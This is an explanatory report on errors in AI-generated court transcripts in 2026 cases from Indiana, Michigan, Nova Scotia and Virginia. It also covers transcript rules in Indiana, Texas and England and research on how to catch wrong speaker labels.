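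An error discovered late is much harder to use. After the appeal, an Indiana defendant has to seek post-conviction relief, a separate proceeding in which he bears the burden of proof. If he loses there and appeals again, he must show that the evidence "leads unerringly and unmistakably" to the opposite result. Ben-Yisrayl faced that standard in 2001, partly because his first appeal lawyer had not reported the remaining defects when the court asked for them in 1994.

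## What happened in other cases with AI-made transcripts?

In 2026, courts in Michigan, Nova Scotia and Virginia dealt with at least three other faulty transcripts. AI's role is better established in these cases than in *Williams*, because either the judge stated it as a fact or the person responsible admitted it. But only the *Williams* transcript is documented to have credited words to the wrong speakers. In the Michigan case the software got a word wrong, and in the other two the kind of error is not public.

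### A question that became a statement

In *United States v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan, the judge had to decide whether Smith had asked for a lawyer. eDiscovery Today, a blog on electronic evidence, gives the fullest account. Smith faces charges of sexually exploiting children and possessing child pornography. Two detectives from the city of Taylor interviewed him on August 1, 2025, the day after his arrest. After a bathroom break, they gave him a printed list of his Miranda rights, which include the right to remain silent and the right to a lawyer, and had him initial each one. One detective also began to read the list aloud.

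The prosecution later gave the defense and the court an AI-generated transcript of the interview. In it, Smith tells the detectives, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and found that Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

If the police keep questioning a suspect who has clearly asked for a lawyer, a court will usually exclude his answers. Berg wrote that the request must be "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal", a standard from the US Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Davis v. United States*. The suspect in *Davis* had said "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer", which was not clear enough. Berg decided that Smith had not clearly asked for a lawyer either, and on June 15, 2026 he refused to exclude the interview.

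The wrong version is not a question and has no "maybe", so it might have met the standard. Berg didn't have to decide whether it did, since Smith never said those words. Patrice, who writes for the legal news site Above the Law, argues that courts have made the right to a lawyer far too hard to invoke. If so, even the wrong version might not have helped Smith, although Patrice's headline says the error "nearly" gave him that right.

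The software replaced one of the sentence's eight words, a word error rate of 12.5 percent. It labeled the speaker correctly, but a wrong label could have done similar damage in the opposite direction. If Smith had clearly demanded a lawyer and the software had credited the demand to a detective, the transcript would have shown no request from Smith.

The mistake did no harm because Berg treated the recording as the evidence and the transcript as an aid to following it. He noted in a footnote that no court reporter had reviewed or verified the text. Patrice credits him with catching the discrepancy. It isn't clear whether Smith's lawyers had relied on the wrong line or had already noticed it.

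eDiscovery Today goes further and suggests that Berg's check of the audio also kept evidence from an iPhone, WhatsApp and police body cameras in the case. That seems overstated. Smith's lawyers attacked the evidence from his home on a separate ground, that the police had entered without a warrant. What he said about a lawyer the next day would not have settled that.

### A false certification in Nova Scotia

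*Arbuckle v. Tanner* resembles *Williams* more closely, because the faulty transcript was of a trial and meant for an appeals court. A father who had separated from his partner in 2024 was appealing an order on parenting time and child support without a lawyer. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) describes what happened next.

The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal required Arbuckle to file a trial transcript and a certificate confirming that he had ordered it from a certified court reporter. He said he had ordered one from Videoplus Transcription Services, and then filed a transcript. Lynn Connors, a lawyer for his former partner, found it was incomplete and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. The court let Arbuckle try again.

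Connors compared Arbuckle's second transcript with one she had ordered independently and found 39 discrepancies. She then contacted the transcriber named on both of Arbuckle's versions, who said she had neither prepared nor certified them. Connors and her co-counsel asked again for a dismissal, this time arguing that Arbuckle had probably faked the certifications.

In late July 2026, Arbuckle admitted that he had used several AI tools to prepare his appeal materials and had given them access to the case files on his computer. He said in a sworn statement that the AI had "hallucinated the formatting" of the transcripts and, without his knowledge, had copied a certification from a genuine transcript among those files.

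A language model that is asked for a court transcript and given a real one to work from may well reproduce the signed page at the end along with the layout. But that doesn't explain why Arbuckle had told the court that the transcript came from Videoplus. Justice Robin Gogan did not accept the excuse. In a passage of the ruling reprinted by LIANS, the insurer of Nova Scotia's lawyers, she wrote that he knew he had not complied with the rules "but carried on".

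Gogan dismissed the appeal on August 12, 2026. Arbuckle had argued that dismissal was extreme because he could easily get properly certified transcripts. Connors already had a transcript that the court could have used, which supported his argument. But Gogan gave far more weight to Arbuckle's misconduct than to anything else. She called it "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and wrote that without diligent opposing lawyers, the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record. She also noted his long history of unsuccessful litigation.

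The appeal ended because the transcripts deceptively appeared to be certified, when no reporter had certified them. Gogan wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". Some coverage makes the errors sound more decisive than they were. *Appeal tossed over AI-faked transcript* (Schmitz, 2026), for example, opens by describing "uncertified AI-generated trial transcripts" with multiple inaccuracies. A litigant who filed a rough AI transcript and labeled it as one would have broken the same filing rules, but the ruling suggests that the court might have let that person fix the problem, as it did after Arbuckle's first attempt.

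The 39 discrepancies are hard to interpret. Mach doesn't report how long the transcript was or how many of the discrepancies involved words, missing passages or speaker labels. Connors also compared two transcripts with each other, not with the recording. Where they differed, Arbuckle's was the obvious one to doubt, but she would have missed any mistake that both contained.

It is also unclear what the AI tools worked from. If Arbuckle gave them the courtroom audio, they may have made ordinary errors in transcribing speech and identifying speakers. If they had only documents, a language model would have had to fill in testimony it had no record of, a much more serious problem than a misheard word.

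### A transcript that a Virginia court refused to release

In *Fairfax v. Fairfax*, the court itself had made the AI transcript. Judge Timothy McEvoy of the Fairfax County Circuit Court refused to release it in an order issued on May 22, 2026. Reason's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* reprints most of the order. Justin Fairfax is a former lieutenant governor of Virginia, which may explain why an outsider wanted to read about his custody trial.

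The court had recently begun to offer machine-made transcripts of its audio recordings to parties who needed them. Nobody proofreads or corrects these transcripts. They are not official records, and nobody may rely on them unless all parties agree and the court issues a further order. On April 17, Lauren Burke, who was neither a party nor a witness, asked for the transcript of the Fairfax trial.

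The court reviewed the transcript and found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies" in the testimony, the lawyers' arguments and the judge's rulings. McEvoy refused to release it because it could mislead readers about the trial, which would be bad for the children involved. He thought outsiders were especially likely to misunderstand such a transcript, which is reasonable because the parties had been at the trial and could recognize at least some of the mistakes.

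The order gives no examples and doesn't explain how the court checked the text. The court had better sources than the transcript, since it had the audio and a court reporter had attended the trial, but McEvoy may have relied on his memory. The "omissions" were missing words, while the "other inaccuracies" could include wrong speaker labels or could just be misheard words.

McEvoy also wrote that certified transcripts by qualified reporters are "far more accurate". That is probably true of text that nobody has proofread, though he cited no measurements. But a human reporter produced the defective transcript that the New York Court of Appeals reviewed in *People v. Meyers*.

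The refusal may have left Burke with no way to read what happened at the trial. Reason estimates that a certified transcript would cost at least hundreds of dollars, and the order mentions only that one should be available to the parties. The order was specific to this request. It relied heavily on the children's interests and did not stop the court from giving machine-made transcripts to parties in other cases.

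### How *Williams* differs

| | *Williams* | *Smith* | *Arbuckle* | *Fairfax* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of transcript | Official trial transcript | Unofficial transcript of a police interview | Trial transcript with a false certification | Unofficial trial transcript |
| Who supplied it | Court reporter | Prosecution | The man who appealed | The court |
| Evidence that AI was used | The errors themselves | Judge's statement | His admission | Court's statement |
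| Known errors | Speakers, words and names | One wrong word that changed the meaning | 39 discrepancies, type not reported | Errors and omissions, no examples |
| Who found them | Appeals judges | Trial judge | Opposing lawyer | Trial court |
| Compared with | Apparently nothing outside the record | Audio | Another transcript | Not stated |
| Did audio exist? | State rules required it | Yes | Probably | Yes |
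| Result | Criticism in a footnote | Interview stayed in evidence | Appeal dismissed | Transcript withheld |

People found the errors in *Smith* and *Arbuckle* by comparing the transcripts with other sources. A suspect might naturally say "But I need to have an attorney here," so Berg would have had little reason to doubt the line without the recording. In *Williams*, the appeals judges seem to have had only the transcript, which was enough to catch three absurd speaker labels.

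Berg had good reasons to listen to the recording. It was already before the court, and one sentence could have decided whether the jury would hear Smith's interview. Felix and his colleagues may not have had such reasons in *Williams*. Simple Justice reports that they could review the case despite the transcript's errors.

The errors in the *Williams* transcript are more worrying in one respect because the transcript was official, even though the error in *Smith* came closer to affecting a ruling. The judges in *Smith* and *Fairfax* knew that nobody had verified the text, so they treated it as unverified. A certified transcript gets the benefit of the doubt, as Arbuckle's might have if Connors had not contacted the transcriber. *Counsel should check that trial transcripts filed on appeal aren't AI-created fakes* (Schmitz, 2026) reports a senior family lawyer's advice to read supposedly certified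 transcripts more closely and earlier in an appeal.

A phone call exposed the false certification in *Arbuckle*, but one might not have helped in *Williams*, where there is no suggestion that anyone forged the reporter's signature. A reporter who had certified the transcript without noticing the wrong speaker labels would presumably have confirmed that it was genuine.

### Why these cases give no error rate

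Four cases can't show how often AI transcripts are wrong. A rate would depend on how many transcripts courts and lawyers made with AI, how long they were and how many errors they contained. The counts in these cases aren't comparable either, because Connors counted every discrepancy she found, the Indiana court gave examples from eleven places, and Berg discussed the one sentence that mattered to the motion.

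The cases are also an unusual sample. Each became known because someone noticed a problem and a judge then wrote about it. Judges have no reason to mention an accurate AI transcript, and they can't write about errors that nobody has found. The Texas ruling on deposition transcripts doesn't add to the count of errors, because it was about who may prepare them.

Courts have caught AI errors far more often in legal filings than in transcripts. Patrice reported in June 2026 that a public tracker kept by Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,600 cases affected by AI hallucinations, such as citations to court decisions that don't exist. Transcript errors may be rarer, or they may just be harder to find. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a cited case in a minute, but finding one wrong word or speaker label can take hours of listening to the recording.

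## Who must check a transcript, and what do the rules allow?

In Indiana, the court reporter must make sure that a transcript is correct, even if another person or a program typed it. The state's transcript rules neither forbid using AI nor require a reporter to disclose its use. They also don't require anyone else to check the transcript before it reaches the appeals judges.

### What the reporter certifies

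The reporter must certify under Rule 28 that the finished transcript is correct. Indiana Code's *33-41-1-5. Transcript of proceedings* (2019) also requires the reporter to certify that it "contains all the evidence given in the cause". The reporter then declares the transcript complete in the notice sent to the parties, Indiana Courts' *Form App. R. 11-1*.

A transcript can be complete and still credit words to the wrong people. Motions, objections and closing arguments aren't evidence, so the three wrong labels in *Williams* would not have made the statutory certificate false, but they do contradict a certification that the transcript is correct. Indiana Courts' transcript standards require the reporter to identify all speakers properly "throughout the Transcript".

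Those standards require speaker labels to start ten spaces from the left margin and reporters to take reasonable steps to keep malware out of the files. They contain no instructions for checking the text, such as a requirement to proofread it or listen to the recording. Perhaps the drafters assumed that nobody would certify a transcript without these checks. A guide for trial courts (Indiana Courts, 2024) treats the reporter's signature on the electronic media as the certificate, and the reporter doesn't have to describe how the transcript was checked.

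The reporter is also responsible for transcription done by outside firms. Indiana has used such firms for appeals since at least 2012, when a pilot assigned 20 cases from five counties to AVTRANZ and eScribers to speed up the work (Indiana Court of Appeals, 2012). A reporter who hires a firm today may never meet the typist or learn what software the typist used, but still has to certify the transcript.

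### What the judge and the lawyers have to do

The trial judge is responsible for the reporter. Under Indiana Code's *Chapter 1. Powers and Duties* (2014), each trial judge appoints an official reporter, who records the evidence "by any approved method". Janelle O'Malley chairs the AI Governance Committee, which the Indiana Supreme Court set up to advise courts on AI. She told Morris, a journalist for the Indiana Capital Chronicle, that judges must manage their staff's use of technology and make sure staff check its output for accuracy.

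A judge can supervise a court reporter without reading the transcript. The reporter files it with the trial court clerk, who sends it to the appeals court, and Indiana courts do not require the judge to approve it at any point. But the judge would be a good person to check it. Judge Marchal could have quickly seen that the transcript was wrong to show him urging the jury to convict.

The appellate rules have not always ensured that the trial judge is told even about late transcripts. Indiana Courts' *Proposed amendment to Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure* (May 2024) suggested requiring a reporter who asks for more time to send the trial judge a copy of the request.

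The lawyers can ask the trial court to correct a transcript, but the transcript rules don't require them to look for errors. But if the reporter misses the filing deadline, the party who is appealing must ask the appeals court to order the reporter to file. A party who waits more than seven days to do so risks losing the appeal, under the rule on reporters' duties published by Indiana Courts. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to pursue a missing transcript, but whether they check one that arrives on time depends on their judgment and the client's budget.

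### Indiana's advice on AI

The current version of Rule 28 took effect on July 1, 2026, three weeks before the decision in *Williams*. It doesn't mention AI, and neither do the transcript standards or the rule that lets reporters hire outside transcribers. If the *Williams* reporter used speech-to-text, using it without disclosing it would not have broken these rules, but certifying an incorrect transcript would have.

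The AI Governance Committee's advice goes further. The committee was formed in the fall of 2024 and released four documents for trial courts a year later, which Morris describes. A bench card, a quick reference for judges, lists the principles of transparency, accountability, awareness and confidentiality. It also lists questions to ask before adopting a tool and warning signs, such as software that doesn't reveal how it reached an answer. A checklist guides courts through planning, drafting, training and monitoring. A buyer's guide covers what to settle with a vendor before signing a contract.

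The fourth document, a set of model policies, matters most for transcripts. O'Malley says the committee advocates "a responsible human review" of AI output before anyone uses it in their work. For a transcript, that would mean that a person checks the draft before the reporter certifies it.

Under the model policies, staff also shouldn't enter personal information or non-public court data into a public chatbot such as ChatGPT, or into a commercial language model in a private cloud. They may use a model installed on a server reserved for judges and staff. A reporter who pasted the transcript of a closed juvenile hearing into ChatGPT would be ignoring this advice even if every speaker label were correct. It isn't clear how this advice applies to the state's own mental health pilot, since mental health cases are usually confidential and the pilot uses a commercial model from Anthropic.

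All this is guidance that local courts can adapt. Judge Andrew Bloch, a member of the committee, says the committee is telling courts to be competent in AI, not to use it. A policy for court staff may not cover an outside typist, and a guide to buying software won't help if the typist's company, rather than the court, bought it.

In Morris's article, Luke Britt, legal counsel at the Marion Superior Court, where a jury convicted Williams, said the court's AI policy aligns with the state guidelines. Staff there use AI for several tasks, including transcript preparation. That makes the appeals court's guess about AI more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Morris doesn't report which transcripts or software were involved, and Britt may have been thinking of the mental health pilot.

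### The Texas ruling on a Skribe.ai transcript

On a narrower issue, the Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026), decided on December 4, that state law does not require a certified reporter to prepare every deposition transcript.

Patrick Hughey had sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination. His lawyer recorded the deposition of a company representative, Ms. Redd, on Zoom and used a service called Skribe.ai to produce the transcript. Skribe runs speech-to-text on the video, and a human transcriptionist who is not a certified reporter helps prepare the text. Ms. Redd reviewed the transcript, made some corrections and certified that it was accurate.

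When Hughey announced three more depositions of the same kind, Reddico asked the trial court to stop them and to forbid use of the first transcript. Reddico relied on a Texas statute under which all depositions "must be reported by a certified shorthand reporter", with limited exceptions. It did not argue that the transcript contained errors. The trial court granted everything Reddico asked for, and an appeals court in Beaumont declined to intervene.

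Chief Justice Blacklock wrote for the Supreme Court that the trial court had misread the law. Texas procedural rules let a party use a written transcription of a non-stenographic recording "to the same extent" as a deposition taken by a stenographer. The statute belongs to a chapter that regulates stenographers and defines shorthand reporting as making a record with shorthand symbols or oral stenography. Blacklock observed that the sentence Reddico relied on, read literally, seems at first to require a certified reporter at every deposition, which is more than Reddico claimed. Reddico accepted that parties could use video recordings, so it needed a reading that allowed the recording but forbade an uncertified transcript of it.

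The court did not endorse Skribe and left any complaints about accuracy to the trial judge, who can order a certified reporter to transcribe the deposition again for good cause. The opponent has to show that the transcript or the method is unreliable, and the use of technology alone is not enough. A lawyer who knowingly or recklessly uses a materially wrong transcript risks severe sanctions. The justices had pointed to such safeguards when they heard the case in October, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Seem Hesitant To Ban AI Deposition Transcripts*.

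Blacklock also declined to decide whether Skribe's product is AI. He suggested the label might be "merely a buzzy way to market" speech-to-text. Language Log made a similar complaint about the Indiana footnote.

Texas has separate rules for official trial transcripts. *Rule 13.1. Duties of Court Reporters and Recorders* (2026) requires the official reporter or recorder to attend court and make a full record, unless the parties agree otherwise. *Hughey* doesn't change that, and its reasoning would be hard to apply to a trial. Ms. Redd could correct the transcript of her own words, but nobody routinely asks a trial's witnesses, lawyers and judge to review theirs. Hughey's notice also named Skribe in advance, so Reddico knew about the software and could have hired a stenographer as well. There is no report that Williams's lawyers received a similar notice about the trial transcript.

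The ruling is a setback for stenographers who wanted Texas to act against such services. *Court Reporters Say Texas Judicial Branch Certification Commission 'Turns a Blind Eye'* (Torralva, 2024) describes reporters' complaints that the state's licensing body let AI deposition companies break the law. One reporter sued the commission. After *Hughey*, the lack of a certified reporter is no longer enough to show that a recorded deposition's transcript is unlawful.

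### Tests and restrictions elsewhere

The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises American state courts, is cautiously interested in transcription software. The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (October 2026) reports that the center has identified both benefits and risks, and presents the software as a promising way to make transcripts more available.

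For AI in general, the National Center for State Courts' *Guidance for implementing AI in courts* recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing documents or drafting internal messages. Courts should assume that AI output may contain errors, have a person review it, and read vendors' contracts and security policies carefully. Preparing a transcript on which a 40-year sentence may depend is not a low-risk task, so a court that followed this advice would have gained experience using AI for lower-risk tasks first.

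England and Wales are testing AI transcription before deciding on its official use. Contracted companies currently produce transcripts for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* reports that the courts service is studying whether the justice ministry's own tool, Justice Transcribe, can meet the required accuracy standards at lower cost. Judges in the immigration and asylum tribunal already use the tool. The Justice AI Unit, the government team behind it, says judges do less manual note-taking and prepare decisions faster. This use is safer than producing official transcripts because a judge who attended the hearing can recognize mistakes in the notes.

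The minister, Sarah Sackman, said that AI transcripts must match the standard of human professionals, according to Digital Watch's *MoJ explores AI for criminal court transcripts*. For speaker labels, that standard will be hard to apply until someone measures how often human transcribers get them wrong. Sackman has also promised procedures for finding, challenging and correcting errors before courts expand their use of AI transcripts, though Solicitor News notes that she gave no details.

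With the Virginia court in *Fairfax*, that makes four approaches, which differ mainly in who takes responsibility for errors:

| Place and type of transcript | Use of software | Protection against errors |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana, official trial transcript | Rules don't mention AI | Reporter certifies that the transcript is correct |
| Texas, recorded deposition | Allowed | Opponent can show that the transcript or method is unreliable |
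| Fairfax County, unofficial trial transcript | Court supplies it to parties | Parties may not rely on it without agreement and a court order |
| England and Wales, Crown Court transcript | Government is testing it | Contracted companies make transcripts for now; minister has promised a correction procedure |

None of these arrangements creates a general duty to disclose the use of AI in an official trial transcript. In Fairfax, the parties know that a machine made the text because the court presents it to them that way. An appeals judge in Indiana gets no such information with a certified transcript.

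A U.S. Senate bill from March 2026, the *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), would direct a task force to report on whether speech-to-text software affects the accuracy of court records. The task force would also examine whether the software changes the words of people with accents, dialects or speech impediments, whether it raises or lowers litigants' costs, and what cybersecurity risks it brings.

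### Shortage, cost and delay

One argument for wider use is that some hearings leave no record. Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told* reports that two legal nonprofits told California's Supreme Court, before it ruled on electronic recording in August 2026, that the shortage of court reporters was a "crisis" for low-income people in civil cases. The ruling could affect more than a million hearings a year, according to KFI AM 640's *California Court Case May Change Court Transcript Future* (2026). These include hearings on divorces and restraining orders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California Courts Turn to Recording When Reporters Are Unavailable* (2026).

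The nonprofits won, in what CalMatters called a blow to court reporters' unions. Los Angeles courts have since made it easier for people in certain cases to get an official audio record if there is no court reporter and they can't afford a private one (Dangelantonio, 2026, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings*).

This is a strong argument for recording but a weaker one for AI, because typists can transcribe recordings, as they have for decades. Software becomes attractive when typists are scarce or too expensive. Even an imperfect draft is useful to someone who would otherwise have no transcript. Williams wasn't in that position, since his trial had a reporter and the state required a recording.

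There is little data on the shortage of court reporters. In a 2025 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 68 percent of judges and court professionals said their courts had been short of staff in the past year, and 61 percent expected shortages to continue. The institute's *2026 Survey of State Courts Report* (2026) describes growing shortages in critical areas. Both surveys cover court staff in general, not just court reporters, and Thomson Reuters sells legal software. Nobody knows how many court reporters Indiana has, so it is hard to say whether the state has a shortage or how severe it is.

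Britain has more concrete evidence on cost. The UK government acknowledged in April 2026 that crime victims had paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for transcripts of their own cases. A cheap draft could greatly help a victim who wants to know what was said in court and doesn't need a document for an appeal.

Vendors emphasize speed. Justice AV Solutions, which makes courtroom recording systems, offers American courts an editable draft made straight from the official recording, according to its press release *AI-Generated Transcripts In An Easy-To-Use, Editable Microsoft Word Format* (2026). Verbit, which sells transcription, argues that such drafts free transcribers from typing every word, leaving them time to review, edit and certify. It also warns that backlogs can threaten a defendant's right to a timely appeal. That concern is real, though Verbit has a financial interest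 in courts sharing it.

The savings depend on how thoroughly someone checks the draft. Listening to a three-day trial with six hours of speech a day takes 18 hours at normal speed, not counting time for corrections. A court that expects savings too large to allow for that time may be relying on the reviewer to skip parts of the recording.

### Accuracy, confidentiality and accountability

Even some companies that sell AI transcription don't recommend using it without human review. In a white paper, Verbit acknowledges that fully automated tools can fall short of the accuracy and reliability that official court records require. Verbit also sells human review, so it has little to lose by saying so. For The Record, which makes digital recording systems for courts, promotes speech-to-text for live captions and searching long recordings, but says these features don't replace the official record.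 It benefits if courts treat the recording as the record and the text as an aid.

Stenographers have objections beyond the error rate. The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) has passed a resolution urging courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal problems of AI, speech recognition, voice cloning and digital recording. The NCRA is especially concerned about proceedings with no stenographer present to verify the chain of custody, the history of who has held and altered a record. In a letter written with its Kentucky affiliate, it calls a stenographic reporter "the gold standard" and argues that the reporter's notes protect the integrity of the transcript.

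Part of this argument is sound, though reporters' jobs are at stake in it. A stenographer in the courtroom can see who is speaking and can later answer for every speaker label. When the work is split among an outside typist, a software company and a reporter who signs the finished transcript, each may assume that another has checked the speakers.

The claim about notes is less convincing. In *Ben-Yisrayl*, a second reporter struggled to read the first one's notes, whereas anyone can play an audio recording. The main stenographer in *Meyers* was present and still typed "blah blah blah". A human reporter is valuable because the court can hold someone responsible for an error, but the court has to find the error first.

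Confidentiality is a separate problem from accuracy, because even an accurate program may send sensitive audio to an outside company. A human transcription service can pose the same risk, but Indiana's model policies and buyer's guide address it only for AI.

Transcript errors are harder to prove when the recording is missing. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Lefley of the law reform group JUSTICE warns about social workers' records, saying that language models can fill gaps in poor audio with plausible text that nobody spoke. Without an authoritative recording, a parent may be unable to disprove an invented quotation, or could falsely deny a real one. Indiana's recording requirement gives trial participants better protection, as long as the equipment worked and the court kept the file.

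## What would catch a wrong speaker label?

Reading the transcript was enough to catch the three wrong labels in *Williams*, because the words didn't fit the speakers named. A simple program could find such mismatches by listing every line under THE BAILIFF that contains "objection" and every speech by THE COURT that runs for pages. The reporter would then have to dismiss a few false alarms, such as the judge's jury instructions.

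This doesn't work when Mr. Ortiz's objection appears under MR. LANE, since either defense lawyer could have made it. Von Neumann and colleagues write that people often spot speaker errors easily, but that no algorithm can reliably classify them from the transcript alone. When the wrong name is plausible, people can't either. The right name then has to come from a microphone, a known voice, someone who was in the room, or the recording.

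### A microphone for each speaker

JAVS's *What Is Digital Court Recording and How Does It Work* (2026) explains that each microphone in a multi-channel system feeds its own audio channel, so a transcriber can play one speaker alone. A patent filing listed by the Canadian Intellectual Property Office describes a court recorder that links a speaker to a channel and measures the channel's volume. Such a recorder could identify who made a two-second objection without having to compare voices, which is hard with so little speech.

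The method fails when people share a microphone, as lawyers and the judge may at the bench. In Indiana's recommended four-channel layout, Mr. Ortiz and Mr. Lane would also share a channel. Verbit (2020) recommends one microphone per speaker but concedes that this isn't always possible. It also warns that omnidirectional microphones, which pick up sound from all around, are a poor choice for keeping channels separate.

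The equipment is fairly cheap. Martel Electronics offers court reporters a four-channel interface with four microphones for about $1,100, although a trial with two defendants would need more channels. No published test appears to measure how many wrong labels such equipment prevents in court. The closest evidence comes from meetings, where Polok and colleagues got fewer errors when they combined several distant microphones.

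JAVS also lists a mute control that lets judges pause the recording during bench conferences. If a lawyer makes a motion during the pause, there will be no audio to show who made it. Turning off the courtroom loudspeakers instead would keep the jury from hearing the conference without interrupting the recording.

### Voice samples taken beforehand

Before the trial, the judge and each lawyer could record a few seconds of speech under their own names. The software would then compare later speech with these samples, so nobody would have to guess who "speaker 3" was. This should prevent most naming errors, such as crediting a lawyer's closing argument to the judge. But if someone saves a sample under the wrong name, the error could affect the transcript of the whole trial.

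He, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, tested voice samples on 16 recorded meetings of three or four people wearing headsets. They measured the share of speech time that the software gave to the wrong person, leaving out overlapping speech:

| Method | Speech given to the wrong person |
|---|---|
| A short sample of each voice | 22.05% |
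| The same, after splitting segments that contained two voices | 17.33% |
| One extra sample per person from the start of the meeting | 12.96% |
| Corrections during the meeting, with new samples from the corrected speech | 10.43% |

Corrections helped only when the software learned from them. When it changed the label but saved no new sample, the rate was 17.67 percent, slightly worse than with splitting alone. The later samples worked better, He and colleagues think, because they came from actual mistakes and matched the sound of the room at that point.

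GPT-4o, a language model, made these corrections in place of real participants, and in a manual check 78.9 percent of its corrections were accurate. In a live pilot, three of the paper's co-authors made 13 spoken corrections, which took a median of 18.5 seconds each. The simulation produced a correction every 104.5 seconds. At those rates, the people in a courtroom would spend more than an hour of a six-hour day correcting the transcript aloud. Having a staff member type the corrections would avoid the interruptions.

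Collecting voice samples from judges and local prosecutors would take little effort, since the court could reuse them. Sampling witnesses and jurors is harder because a voice profile could help identify them in other recordings. The court would need rules on who may keep the profiles and for how long. Very short remarks would still be hard to match, even to a good sample.

### A live log of who is speaking

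Someone watching the trial can write down who is talking. Under North Dakota Courts' *Court Recording Procedures*, the operator listens through headphones and keeps a log, and may ask people to speak into a microphone or spell their names. A log entry such as "2:05, Ms. Hale, closing argument" would reveal the error if a transcript credited the next 20 minutes to the judge. The log could also show whether Mr. Ortiz or Mr. Lane objected, if the operator had time to note it.

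After a pilot in twelve federal courts, the Federal Judicial Center's *Digital Audio Recording Technology* (1999) reported that typed log notes were better than handwritten ones and easier to take. Current software, such as the program described in For The Record's *FTR Gold Product Sheet* (2026), links searchable notes to moments in the recording. Neither source measures how many wrong labels a log prevents.

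The main demand is on the operator's attention. For The Record also sells software for monitoring several courtrooms from one place. This saves wages, but an operator who follows three trials can't log every objection in each.

Even people with only one task struggle to work at the speed of speech. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups corrected machine-made captions while a video kept playing. They lowered the word error rate from 9.3 to 6.2 percent, so about two thirds of the errors remained. Fifteen participants said they had trouble following the video after making a correction. Logging names is less work than correcting words, but a burst of objections could overwhelm an operator in the same way.

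A log is useful only if it still exists when someone disputes a label. Michigan Courts standards put log notes and jury seating charts under the same records rules as the recordings.

### Software that marks doubtful labels

Diarization software already calculates how well each clip matches each voice, so it could flag clips that match two voices almost equally well. In the invented example, the objection scored 0.57 for Mr. Lane and 0.52 for Mr. Ortiz, which is close enough that someone should listen to the clip.

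Evidence from a related task is modestly encouraging. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 people read sentences aloud, listened to a synthetic voice play back what the software had recognized, and judged whether it was correct. They were right 85 percent of the time when the voice slowed down only for doubtful results, 80 percent when it spoke at normal speed, 79 percent with a warning beep, and 76 percent when it was always slow. The difference between 85 and 80 percent was not statistically significant. When participants had to point to the individual errors, they found only 49 percent.

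False alarms are a practical problem. In a pilot, Nowrin and Vertanen chose a threshold that flagged 85 percent of the faulty results but also 25 percent of the correct ones. If software for speaker labels did equally well on a trial with 3,000 turns, three of them mislabeled, it would flag about 750 turns, of which only two or three would be mislabeled. Checking those is much less work than checking the whole trial, but a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real error too.

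Confidence scores also miss naming errors. If someone named the prosecutor's voice THE COURT, every clip of the closing argument would still match its group closely, so the software would flag nothing.

### A full check against the audio

Someone who knows the voices and listens to the whole recording could catch any of these errors. Listening takes at least 18 hours for a three-day trial. Whether it works depends on how well people correct a draft that already looks finished.

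The best results come from medicine. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated. Professional transcriptionists edited the software's drafts, and then the doctors reviewed and signed them:

| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with an error that could affect care |
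|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 7.4 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 32 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 17 |

The transcriptionists removed about 94 percent of the errors, which is strong evidence that trained people can repair a poor draft. But each recording was one person's dictation, so no words could be credited to the wrong speaker. Zhou and colleagues also consulted the transcriptionists' version when preparing the correct text, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

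One mistake that survived both reviews was in an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor dictated that the patient should take it every four hours as needed, but the software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The order still reads like a normal prescription, much as an objection under the wrong lawyer's name reads like a normal objection.

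Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, measured how common such plausible errors are. They ran CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, on clear recordings of 13 young British men with regional accents. Of the words and phrases that the software wrongly substituted, 26.5 percent made sense and sounded like the original but changed the meaning. In one case "both of us" became "both of you". The researchers, who are trained in phonetics, missed several errors in their first rounds of correction. They also report a pilot study in which fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong pronouns and place names, although the audio was good.

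A possible reason is priming, in which reading a word makes a listener more likely to hear it. Earlier research found that an existing transcript can change what people hear in an unclear recording. Harrington and colleagues want more tests of how strongly machine-made drafts prime listeners.

People also miss errors in fluent drafts when no audio is involved. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 doctors edited 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes by writing the replies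 themselves.

These experiments suggest that a full check catches most errors but is most likely to miss plausible ones. None of them tested speaker labels, but a reviewer who sees MR. LANE beside a clip may well be inclined to hear Mr. Lane. Courts could reduce this risk by hiding the names until the reviewer has written down who is speaking, then comparing the answer with the transcript.

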